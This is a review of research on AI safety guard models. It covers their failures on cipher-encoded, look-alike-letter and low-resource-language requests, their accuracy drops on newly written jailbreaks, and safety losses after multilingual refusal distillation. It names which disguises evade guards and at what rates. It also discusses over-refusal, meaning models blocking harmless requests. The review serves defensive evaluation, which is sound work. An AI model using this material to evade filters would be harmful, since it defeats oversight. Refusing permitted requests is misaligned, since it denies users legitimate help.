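The lack of harmless requests can change which model looks better. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four open assistants on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, both in plain text and with the letters replaced by look-alikes. In plain text, a Llama model and a Qwen model both refused 92% of the harmful requests and about 10% of the harmless ones. With look-alike letters, the Qwen model refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones, while the Llama model refused 99% of both. A test with only harmful requests would have ranked the Llama model higher, even though that model no longer distinguished harmful requests from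 harmless ones.

### Changing or mixing the generators

Another generator might do better if the first one's output was repetitive. Lee and colleagues tried six generators with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and each raised the student's average AUPRC above the 0.796 it reached without generated data. The smallest, the Gemma model used in the main experiment, gave the highest average at 0.836, while the other five gave 0.812 to 0.822. Much of Gemma's lead came from results on ToxicChat.

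None of the six generators made a clear difference on the two tests where Gemma's data had not helped. AUPRC ranged from 0.877 to 0.884 on HarmBench, against 0.881 without generated data, and from 0.826 to 0.838 on WildGuardMix, against 0.834. All six generators received the same kind of instruction and seeds, so they probably shared the same gaps. Lee and colleagues did not test these students on encoded requests or try mixing the generators.

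The closest evidence on mixing data from several models comes from *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, which tested assistants. Schaffelder and Gatt had language models answer about 15,000 everyday questions. In one version of the dataset, a single Llama model wrote all the answers, and in another, four models from different developers each wrote some of them. The researchers trained Llama assistants on each version and gave them harmful questions wrapped in jailbreak prompts. A judge model rated each answer for harm and quality, and the researchers counted the answers that scored high on both.

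The effect of mixing answers from different source models depended on the size of those models. For an assistant with 8 billion parameters, training on answers from one small model appeared riskiest. The assistant trained this way produced 36.3% of the high-quality harmful answers from the four assistants compared, while an even split would have been 25%. For a 70-billion-parameter assistant, mixing became riskier as the source models grew. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that answers from different developers' large models may follow conflicting rules about when to refuse, but they did not test this.

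The study used ordinary training questions, so it shows how mixed sources can weaken existing safety training, not how well they teach a model to detect harm. The four models differed in style and safety training as well as wording. Mixing generators may reduce repetition in a guard model's training data, but there is no evidence that it would supply encoded requests unless the developer asked for them.

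### Guard models on encoded text since 2024

Two years after HarmAug, guard models still miss most requests written in a cipher or a computer encoding, unless another component decodes the text first. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 on 1,879 harmful requests. It caught 82% of them in plain English, 32.73% in Zulu, 4.84% in a letter-shift cipher and 2.55% in a standard computer encoding.

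Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Unread or Unenforced?*. They tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model, on 100 harmful requests in each of 19 encodings. A short note before each request named the encoding.

| Kind of encoding | Number tested | Blocked by Llama Guard 3, per 100 | Blocked by WildGuard, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
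| Ciphers and computer encodings | 12 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| Letters in reverse order | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Words in reverse order | 1 | 65 | 73 |
| Replaced, added or invisible characters | 5 | 0 to 92 | 0 to 75 |

Neither Llama Guard 3 nor WildGuard blocked any requests written in numeric character codes, the notation used in the HarmAug test. Both did much better, though not reliably, when the words were still recognizable. On one typographic disguise, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 requests and WildGuard blocked none.

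Some of the blocking was indiscriminate. Llama Guard 3 blocked 92 of the 100 harmful requests written with look-alike letters, but also 39 of 100 harmless ones on the same topics. Even in plain text, it blocked 23 of the harmless requests and WildGuard blocked 45.

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether a guard that lets an encoded request through cannot decode it, or decodes it but fails to flag it. More labelled examples can correct the second problem but cannot help much with the first. The team tested the general-purpose models that the two guards are based on. The Llama model could not decode 12 of the 19 encodings at all, and the Mistral model could not decode 14.

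They then trained a simple detector to recognize harmful content from each guard's internal activity on plain text, and applied it to the encoded requests. When invisible characters were added to the text, Llama Guard 3 let 17 of the 100 harmful requests through, and the detector detected harmful content in the guard's internal activity for about eight of them. WildGuard let 29 through, and the detector did the same for about seven. The detector gave no usable results for ciphers, so it is likely but not established that the guards missed those requests because they couldn't read them.

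Newer guards have these failures too. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason before they answer, covers 18 guard models, and none defended effectively against requests hidden in a letter cipher or a computer encoding. When judging the reasoning that models produced in response to such requests, two versions of Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.00%, meaning they correctly flagged almost nothing.

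General comparisons of guards can leave out encoded requests. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lists encoding among the known ways to disguise a harmful request. Its six datasets for comparing guards include jailbreaks, requests in several languages and harmless prompts, but no set of encoded requests.

### Attempts to close the gap

One remedy is to decode the text before passing it to the guard. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that uses an embedding model with only 33 million parameters, which represents encoded requests much like harmless ones. With a decoding step that took less than a tenth of a millisecond, the guard caught every request in the one computer encoding tested. Such a decoder handles only the encodings its designers anticipated.

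Yang and colleagues measured how many harmful requests Llama Guard 3 caught across ten kinds of jailbreak, three of which used a computer encoding, a cipher or Zulu. The guard caught 57.65% on its own and 76.23% with a step that decoded or translated those three. Training it on 940 jailbreak examples instead raised the figure to 92.31%, and combining both methods raised it to 94.05%. With both methods, the guard caught 98.74% of requests in the computer encoding and 84.91% in the cipher, but only 76.33% in Zulu.

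The large gain from training is open to the same doubts as the HarmAug result. All 940 training examples were labeled "unsafe", and they covered the same ten kinds of jailbreak as the test. The same request could also appear in training with one kind of jailbreak and in the test with another. The false alarm rate was only about 1%, but the team measured it on ordinary English instructions. The guard might therefore have learned to block anything encoded or written in Zulu, and the test would not have detected this.

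Tests that include harmless disguised text show that a guard can wrongly block it more often than clean text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a compact guard trained on thousands of requests with altered characters and tested on similar ones in Russian. On clean requests, it missed 4.1% of the harmful ones and blocked 1.6% of the harmless ones. On the five kinds of disguise for which the paper reports the number of training examples, it missed between 8% and 14% and wrongly blocked between 8% and 26%. False alarms were most common on text typed with the wrong keyboard layout, effectively a simple letter cipher, although the guard had trained on 3,548 examples of it.

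Detectors that use the assistant's internal activity work on some encoded text. The classifier in *OMNIGUARD* (2025) classified requests correctly 86.22% of the time across 53 natural languages and 73.06% across 20 ciphers. It depends on the assistant being able to read the text. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), similar detectors scored about 60%, where guessing would score 50%, on five ciphers that the underlying Llama model could not read. This failure is less dangerous because the assistant can't read the requests either.

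Monitoring the assistant while it writes its answer may work better, because the assistant has to work out what an encoded request means to respond to it. *TrajGuard* (2026) reports that such a monitor cut the average success rate of cipher attacks on four assistants to roughly 14%, while Llama Guard 3 failed badly on the same attacks. The monitor needs no additional training, but it needs access to the assistant's internal states, which a company using someone else's model through an online service normally doesn't have.

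## Guard models tested on newly written requests

A guard model can also miss a harmful request in plain English if the request doesn't resemble the model's training examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guard models on English prompts, 1,300 from public sources and 145 written for the study. About half of the new prompts presented the request as research or business.

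Young measured each guard's accuracy, the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that it classified correctly. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concluded that high benchmark scores can be misleading, perhaps because guards have trained on the test prompts. He recommended that developers judge guards mainly by how well they generalize.

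The table shows results by category, pooled across guards. An error is a wrong verdict or an output from which the scoring program could not extract a verdict.

| Kind of harmful prompt | Number | Errors | Judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| New: business framing | 28 | 96.8% | 87.3% |
| New: borderline cases | 10 | 88.9% | 87.8% |
| New: complex scenarios | 10 | 84.4% | 81.1% |
| New: social pressure | 10 | 84.4% | 82.2% |
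| New: research framing | 47 | 76.6% | 73.8% |
| Public: jailbreaks collected online | 401 | 56.9% | 45.9% |
| Public: second jailbreak collection | 299 | 54.8% | 45.0% |
| Public: JailbreakBench, by category | 100 | 8.9–27.8% | 7.8–24.4% |

These percentages are correct only if they cover nine guards. Young's comparison of public and new prompts also leaves out the tenth, a community version of Llama Guard. The guard that did best on prompts with a business framing caught only a quarter of them.

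### Counting only the harmful prompts

The public set contained 500 harmless prompts out of 1,300, while the new set had only 10 out of 145. A guard that let every prompt through would have an accuracy of 38.5% on the public set and 6.9% on the new one, a drop of about 32 points with no change in its behavior.

The rows in Young's table of sources add up to 1,545 prompts, but the stated total is 1,445. The extra 100 are all harmless prompts. The stated totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts are probably right, because they reproduce the guards' overall accuracies.

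Those totals let us estimate how many harmful prompts each guard caught. Qwen3Guard classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Depending on how many of the ten harmless prompts are among those 49, it caught 39 to 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29% to 36%. It caught about 767 harmful prompts in the whole test, so it caught 718 to 728 of the 800 public ones, or 90% to 91%. The last two columns below show the same calculation for all nine guards.

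| Guard | Reported accuracy, public | Reported accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
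| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |

Qwen3Guard does score lower on the new prompts than on the public ones, by between 53 and 62 points. Llama Guard 3-8B's reported drop of 26 points almost disappears, because it missed most harmful prompts in both sets. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set, so its gap is small more because it did poorly on the public prompts than because it did well on the new ones.

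Granite Guardian 3.2-5B was also wrong on 34% of harmless prompts. But in Young's error analysis, it judged only 12.5% of harmful prompts to be harmless. For more than a third of the harmful prompts, the scoring program apparently found no verdict. Granite Guardian answered the prompt as a chatbot would in 11.1% of its responses, sometimes with harmful content, and Nemotron did so in 13.6%. If a system blocked every request without a clear verdict, it would miss far fewer harmful prompts with Granite Guardian than the guard's accuracy suggests, but it would also block more harmless ones.

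### Doubtful labels and the case for contamination

Some of the new prompts that Young expected guards to block look harmless. The published examples include a question about which household chemicals are unsafe to mix, a request to explain how an organization could detect and limit a disinformation campaign, and a bereaved customer's plea to return a purchase late. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard could reasonably allow all three. The error rate of nearly 97% on business framing may therefore partly reflect disagreement about what a guard should block. Young also acknowledges choosing attack styles that seemed likely to succeed.

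The public labels have problems too. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) checked 2,674 prompts from JailbreakHub, which appears to be the source of Young's largest group of public jailbreaks. It found 938 reusable jailbreaks, only 72 of which came with a harmful request. Most of the other 1,736 prompts were role-play stories or other text that could not be combined with an arbitrary request. Llama Guard looks for harmful content, so it may pass a jailbreak template that contains no harmful request. This could help explain why it caught so few of the public prompts.

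Changing Qwen3Guard's instructions moved its overall accuracy by only one point, so a badly worded instruction is unlikely to have caused its drop. Young did not examine the guards' training data and acknowledges that contamination is unproven, since a guard can do well on familiar sources without having seen the test prompts.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, showed that detectors trained on the internal activity of language models did worse on datasets left out of their training. The study used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of jailbreaks, harmful requests, injected instructions and harmless text. Fomin measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. With a Llama model, the score was 0.996 on new prompts from the datasets used in training. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training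 in turn and tested on it. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

Drawing training and test prompts from the same source was enough to raise the score. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, and 11 of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so identifying one of those datasets also revealed the correct label. Scores also dropped without a shared source on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, so one-sided datasets were not the only cause. Reweighting the examples and several other standard remedies did not eliminate the drop.

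Accuracy on individual datasets fell by 1 to 25 points, much less than Qwen3Guard's drop in Young's test. The rest of that drop could come from harder prompts, disputed labels, leaked test data or a mixture. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) suggest another possible cause in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They tested guards on 32,460 human-labelled examples in 15 categories and concluded that different threats need different decision boundaries, which are hard to fit into one model. Their alternative, which uses specialized guards, generalized better to unfamiliar data.

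### Training on rewritten harmful prompts

The training data for the Granite Guardian models included generated attacks. Padhi and colleagues applied the disguising rewrites described earlier one at a time and in random groups of three, to see whether the generator could combine them. They added jailbreaks found by automated searches against Mixtral and Granite models, and expanded a set of seed attacks that included social engineering. Young's new prompts also use social pressure and professional pretexts, so this training could plausibly have helped.

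The evidence for that is weak. Padhi and colleagues describe the 3.0 models, but Young tested versions 3.2 and 3.3, whose training data may differ. Granite Guardian 3.3-8B also lost 37.9 points of accuracy in Young's test, although it is in the same family as the guard with the smallest gap.

WildGuard lost 45.6 points even though it had also trained on disguised requests. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a training set with more than 11,000 harmful prompts rewritten using tactics from real conversations, and a similar number of harmless prompts rewritten the same way.

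The recount is somewhat more favourable. Among guards that misclassified no more than 12% of harmless prompts, Granite Guardian 3.3-8B and WildGuard caught the largest shares of the new harmful prompts, roughly 43–50% and 37–44% respectively. Qwen3Guard, which had a similar error rate on harmless prompts, caught 29–36%. Training on rewritten attacks may have contributed to this lead, but the guards also differ in their base models, labels and other data. A convincing test would be to train one model with and without the rewritten prompts and compare the two versions on attacks from an independent source.

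### A perfect score followed by zero

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop. The team compared their own small detector with others on two tests. The first has 50 prompts written by a language model, some of which the team acknowledges may reproduce publicly known attacks. The second is JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 prompts from JailbreakBench that the team treated as unseen. A classifier called ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on the first test and 0.000 on the second.

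Neves and colleagues take this as evidence of memorization, but the classifier was also tested on a different task from the one it was built for. Fomin describes ProtectAI v2 as a dedicated detector of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. JBB-Behaviors consists of direct requests, half of them harmful, without injected instructions. A detector built to find hidden instructions could miss every harmful request without having memorized anything.

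The zero also conflicts with the study's stated method of calculating F1, which takes the best score over a range of thresholds. On a test where half the requests are harmful, a threshold low enough to flag everything gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667, so the best score over all thresholds cannot be lower than 0.667. The zero must therefore come from a fixed threshold or a very limited search. ProtectAI v2's AUROC on this test was 0.600, which is poor but better than guessing.

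GuardNet's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.714, not far above the score it would get by flagging every prompt. It caught 85% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 53% of the harmless ones.

An early version of the model scored 0.46 on an outside dataset. The score rose to 0.87 after the team added sources with more languages and attack techniques, without changing the model's design. When the team later removed sources for licensing reasons, F1 fell by about 0.16, and training for longer recovered only 0.023. These comparisons were exploratory, and the team doesn't say how similar the added data was to the test set. Still, the results suggest that longer training could not make up for missing kinds of examples.

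### A reasoning guard and a related test set

A guard that reasons about a request might rely less on how closely the request resembles earlier examples. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes such a guard, ARBITER, built from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. ARBITER writes a short argument that the prompt is harmless and another that it is harmful, compares them, and gives a verdict. If it judges the prompt harmful, it also lists the words that led to the verdict. The base model wrote its own training arguments, so the method needs no larger teacher model.

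Ordinary training averages the error over every token, so the long arguments count for far more than the one-word verdict. Islam and colleagues instead calculated the average separately for each part of the output and used the weighted sum

L = Σ λᵢLᵢ

where Lᵢ is the average error on part i and λᵢ is its weight. The verdict and the listed words each had a weight of 1, while the arguments had a weight of 0.1. A further term rewarded the model when its comparison agreed with the argument for the correct verdict.

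The version of ARBITER trained on WildGuardMix caught 96.15% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks, and wrongly flagged 7.62% of the harmless ones. An earlier guard, AprielGuard, caught about as many but wrongly flagged 31%. Islam and colleagues call this an out-of-domain test because ARBITER was not trained on WildJailbreak.

However, according to Rao and colleagues, the disguised prompts in WildGuardMix come from WildTeaming, the same rewriting system that produced WildJailbreak. The test therefore shows that ARBITER can handle new prompts from a familiar system, but provides little evidence about attacks made in other ways. ARBITER's F1 of 97.64% is also less impressive than it looks, because a guard that flagged every prompt would score about 95%. The published rates imply that the test had between nine and ten harmful prompts for every harmless one.

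The same version scored lower on less closely related datasets, with 89.10% on WildGuardMix's own test, 81.85% on AEGIS2.0 and 67.98% on ToxicChat. On AEGIS2.0 it caught 92% of harmful prompts but wrongly flagged 38% of harmless ones. Some of these errors may reflect different definitions of harm, since Mo and colleagues found that safety datasets use inconsistent categories.

Islam and colleagues also compared ARBITER with a model trained to give its verdict without reasoning. ARBITER scored between 0.2 and 6.3 points higher in five of six tests on outside datasets. It scored about three points lower in the sixth, where the models were trained on WildGuardMix and tested on ToxicChat. The two models differed in both reasoning and the way errors were averaged, so the comparison cannot show how much the reasoning contributed. A model with reasoning and ordinary averaging scored 49.88% in the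 sixth test, compared with 71.92% for the model without reasoning.

The reasoning also made the guard about ten times slower, at 0.66 seconds per prompt. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) uses trained ARBITER models as teachers for a more efficient guard.

### Detectors as attacks change

Guards also face new requests because attackers change their methods. Piet and colleagues measured the effect on a detector using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained the detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

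They then retrained the detector every week on its own predictions. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged detector. Retraining with correct labels did no better, so the method needed no human labelling after the first month.

Retraining a jailbreak detector on its own verdicts worked only when the detector had a good start. A detector that began with one week of labelled data caught 97.5% of jailbreaks after this retraining, with 1% of harmless prompts wrongly flagged. That was slightly fewer than the 98.0% it caught without retraining. If the detector mistakes a new attack for a harmless prompt, that mistake also goes into its training data.

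The dataset probably made gradual adaptation easier. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates. The team sampled these templates according to their popularity on a website and combined them with different harmful requests, so many later attacks reused templates that the detector had already seen. The study also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it.

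The retrained detector did much worse on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from its training data, catching only 10% and 14% of those that produced harmful answers. A second system caught 51% and 79%, respectively. It runs only after an assistant has given a harmful answer, separating the jailbreak from the request and testing whether the jailbreak also works with other harmful requests. It is therefore better suited to finding new attacks for analysts to add to the training data than to blocking them on first use.

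## Refusals from one teacher, taught to students in ten languages

A developer can try to make an assistant refuse harmful requests in many languages by translating the requests and training the assistant on a stronger model's answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with three student models in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. One became much less safe, another became slightly less safe, and the third barely changed.

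The prompts came from XSafety, a safety test that Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) presented in *All Languages Matter*. It has 2,800 requests, each in English, Chinese, Spanish, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Bengali, so the training set of about 28,000 prompts held only a tenth as many distinct requests. Wang and colleagues translated the requests by machine and had professional translators correct the results twice. The second round changed only 3.4% of the texts, so bad translation is unlikely to explain the students' failures.

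The teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, answered every prompt, and the team trained the students on those answers unchanged. The students were Google's Gemma-2-2B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, all of which had already been through safety training.

The team tested the students on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages from *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). The training data included English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, but none of the other six test languages, such as Swahili and Javanese.

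### Low-rank fine-tuning

HarmAug's student learned to match its teacher's probabilities. OpenAI does not reveal o1-mini's probabilities, so these students learned to reproduce its written answers instead. The loss for each token was −log p, where p is the probability the student gave to the token o1-mini had written.

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in a model's weight matrices. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, freezes each original matrix W₀ and trains a small correction to it:

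W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r limits how complicated the correction can be, and α sets its strength. Zhang and colleagues used r = 16 and α = 32. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that rank means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Across a whole student model, they trained about 0.5% of the parameters.

Developers use the method because it takes little compute and should leave most of a model's knowledge intact. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that even a rank-1 correction could teach reasoning models to refuse with little loss of reasoning ability. The advantage disappeared when they trained an ordinary instruction-following model, which is more like Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

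Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does not seem to have caused the safety failure. When Zhang and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights, its attack success rate was 19.8%, close to the 21.6% with LoRA. Lowering the learning rate or changing the number of passes through the data did not produce an overall improvement either.

### Attack success before and after training

GPT-4o judged each answer safe, unsafe or invalid (nonsensical or irrelevant), and only unsafe answers counted as successful attacks. The table gives attack success rates in percent, before and after training. The first column of results also includes English.

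| Model | All ten languages | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese (high-resource) | Arabic, Korean, Thai (medium-resource) | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese (low-resource) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 → 21.6 | 2.9 → 16.9 | 5.6 → 24.2 | 7.2 → 25.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 → 8.3 | 2.7 → 4.4 | 6.1 → 7.9 | 8.0 → 14.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 → 13.9 | 8.6 → 9.2 | 10.2 → 13.8 | 20.2 → 20.4 |

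The team repeated the training to see how much the results varied. Gemma's five runs averaged 19.7% and Qwen's averaged 8.6%, and the rate in every run was higher than that student's starting rate.

Llama's rise was not statistically significant. Its four runs gave 13.9%, 11.9%, 11.7% and 12.0%, and the table shows the highest. They average 12.4%, about the same as the original Llama, rather than the 12.73% that Zhang and colleagues report. But in the three lower runs, the share of safe answers fell from 77% to about 71% because more answers were invalid.

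Attack success also rose for larger students, from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama-2-13B and from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma-3-12B. For Qwen3-14B it rose from 6.9% to 7.7%, a difference of only 27 answers out of 3,150.

### Languages seen and unseen in training

Results for the three language groups are a poor measure of transfer, because each group contains one language from the training set and two from outside it. Results for individual languages are more useful.

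Llama's attack success rate fell by two to three points in Chinese, which was in its training data, and in Italian, Swahili and Javanese, which were not. In Javanese it also gave half as many invalid answers and many more safe ones. That could be transfer, but each fall in attack success amounts to only five to ten prompts.

Qwen became more fluent in Swahili without becoming safer. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid. Training lowered that share by about ten points, and unsafe answers rose by a similar amount. Its poor Swahili had been preventing some unsafe answers, just as weak assistants gave fewer of them when they could not read encoded requests. A ten-point rise in one language would account for about one point of Qwen's overall rise of 2.6.

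Gemma got worse in all three groups. If the published averages are right, its attack success rate in English also rose, from about 3% to about 17%. English was in the training set, so a failure to transfer to new languages cannot fully explain the result. Training a student on prompts in many languages is not enough by itself to make it behave safely in those languages.

A similar experiment had better results. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained students on XSafety prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested them on MultiJail. GPT-4o wrote the answers and was instructed to politely refuse unsafe questions. The rates below are percentages that count invalid answers as failures, so they are not comparable with those above.

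| Language | In training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | 11.4 → 11.1 | 12.7 → 3.8 | 36.8 → 35.9 |
| Bengali | Yes | 14.0 → 1.6 | 22.2 → 8.9 | 49.5 → 12.4 |
| Thai | No | 10.8 → 0.6 | 9.5 → 2.5 | 51.4 → 95.9 |
| Swahili | No | 69.5 → 50.8 | 94.9 → 96.2 | 32.1 → 94.9 |
| Javanese | No | 39.4 → 6.4 | 19.7 → 35.9 | 9.5 → 7.3 |
| All ten languages | | 21.2 → 8.5 | 21.7 → 17.1 | 22.0 → 26.0 |

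Safe behaviour sometimes carried over to unseen languages, but the languages varied by student model. Llama-3-8B improved in all three unseen languages shown here, while Llama-2-7B failed on nearly every prompt in Thai and Swahili.

Llama-3-8B's improvement also came with a drop in its score on a multilingual knowledge test, from 48.2% to 17.7%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With a score that low, the model may be refusing requests without understanding them.

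Qin and colleagues got better results by using the student model as its own teacher. They gave a frozen copy of the model the English version of each prompt, and the copy reasoned in English and guided the student's answer in the other language. Llama-3-8B's failure rate fell to 2.0%, and its knowledge score did not change. The method only works if the student is already safe in English.

### Three proposed causes

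Zhang and colleagues blame three things for the loss of safety: borderline answers in the training data, weaknesses inherited from the teacher, and forgetting.

The team used Gemma-3-12B to classify the teacher's 28,190 answers. It labelled 57.2% as simple refusals and 33.1% as borderline, meaning technically safe but discussing a sensitive subject closely. The remaining 9.7% fit neither label and could include harmful or irrelevant answers. The students trained on all 28,190 answers.

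Much of this comes from the prompts. XSafety includes messages from users in distress, requests for opinions, role play, and multiple-choice questions that ask which option is dangerous. A flat refusal would be a poor reply to many of these. A student trained on the teacher's replies therefore learned to engage with many prompts that resemble harmful ones. In one test example, the teacher refused a Korean question about handling a dangerous pathogen, while the trained Llama offered safety precautions.

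There is little evidence that the students inherited the teacher's weaknesses. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that training amplified its flaws. They did not check whether the students failed on the same prompts as the teacher, and they tested only one teacher. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher's weakened safety can pass to a student through harmless-looking data, but warns especially about teachers and students built on the same base model. The students in Zhang and colleagues' study came from different developers than their teacher.

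Forgetting occurs when training on a narrow new task erases earlier learning. Zhang and colleagues consider it the most important cause and cite the students' losses on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their follow-up experiment, in which they removed the borderline answers and trained new students on simple refusals alone, weakens that argument. All figures are percentages.

| Student | Attack success, original | After all answers | After simple refusals | Mathematics, original | After all answers | After simple refusals |
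|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

Llama and Qwen became safer than they were originally, but lost about as much mathematical ability as before. A loss of mathematical ability is therefore poor evidence that a student has also lost its ability to refuse.

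After this experiment, borderline answers are the best supported of the three causes, but the experiment changed several other things too. The new training set was 43% smaller and also lacked the answers that were neither borderline nor simple refusals, including any harmful ones. The remaining prompts were those the teacher had refused, which are probably more like the plainly harmful prompts in MultiJail. Training on a random sample of the same size would have separated some of these effects.

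The team did not measure over-refusal either. Students trained only on refusals may refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in the experiment on changes of tense. Cleaner refusals have helped elsewhere, though. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used filtered refusals in 12 European languages to restore safe behaviour in Llama models whose tendency to refuse had been removed.

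### Damage from fine-tuning itself

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless. Zhang and colleagues had no control to measure that effect. They would have needed to train the same students in the same way on o1-mini's answers to everyday questions in the same ten languages.

The nearest substitute comes from Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026). In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, they trained Gemma-2-2B, also with LoRA, on about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. When they trained it with its chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's), its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench (a set of harmful requests) rose from 16.0% to 53.2%. Without the template, the rate rose only to 28.7%.

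Harmless data can therefore do more damage to this student than o1-mini's answers did, at least on one test. On SORRY-Bench, the rates for small Llama and Qwen models rose much less than Gemma's, by 2.0 and 5.4 points, so Gemma may be unusually fragile. But on HarmBench, Gemma's rate rose by under two points and Llama's by ten, so the effect's size depends heavily on the test.

The language of the harmless data also matters. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated harmless data into nine languages and trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on it. The effect on safety depended on both the training language and the test language, and in some combinations the models complied with four times as many harmful requests. An English control would therefore not be enough for a study in ten languages.

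Both the answers and the fine-tuning itself probably contributed to Gemma's decline. Removing borderline answers cut its attack success rate from 21.6% to 12.0%. That is still more than double the original rate, and a training set of simple refusals is unlikely to explain the remaining increase.

### A model judge in ten languages

All these rates depend on GPT-4o's verdicts, and GPT-4o comes from the same company as the teacher. Zhang and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on 300 answers. People labelled 136 unsafe and GPT-4o labelled 150, which the team reports as a discrepancy of 4.6%. That figure compares only the totals, so the two could have disagreed on many more answers, with disagreements in opposite directions cancelling out. For low-resource languages, people read machine translations into English, which may have concealed problems in the original answers.

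The team also had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge 3,150 of Llama's answers. It labelled 1.9 percentage points more of them unsafe than GPT-4o did, a larger gap than Llama's reported change after training. The judges' counts of safe answers nearly matched in English, at 307 and 305, but in Swahili Claude counted 111 and GPT-4o counted 88.

Other studies give reason for caution about using models as judges. Qin and colleagues had three models judge 280,000 answers in ten languages as acceptable or not, and the judges split two to one on about 13% of them. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found that a model judge agreed with native speakers of Indian languages more closely on whether an answer was safe than on finer scores. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that researchers often relied on a single judge and trusted it too much.

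Differences of this size cannot explain Gemma's rise of nearly 17 points, but Qwen's rise of 2.6 points is less certain. Using the same judge, GPT-4o, before and after training cancels some of its bias, but not if training changes the style of the answers and GPT-4o scores the new style differently. Repeating the training runs would not help, because GPT-4o would make the same scoring error each time.

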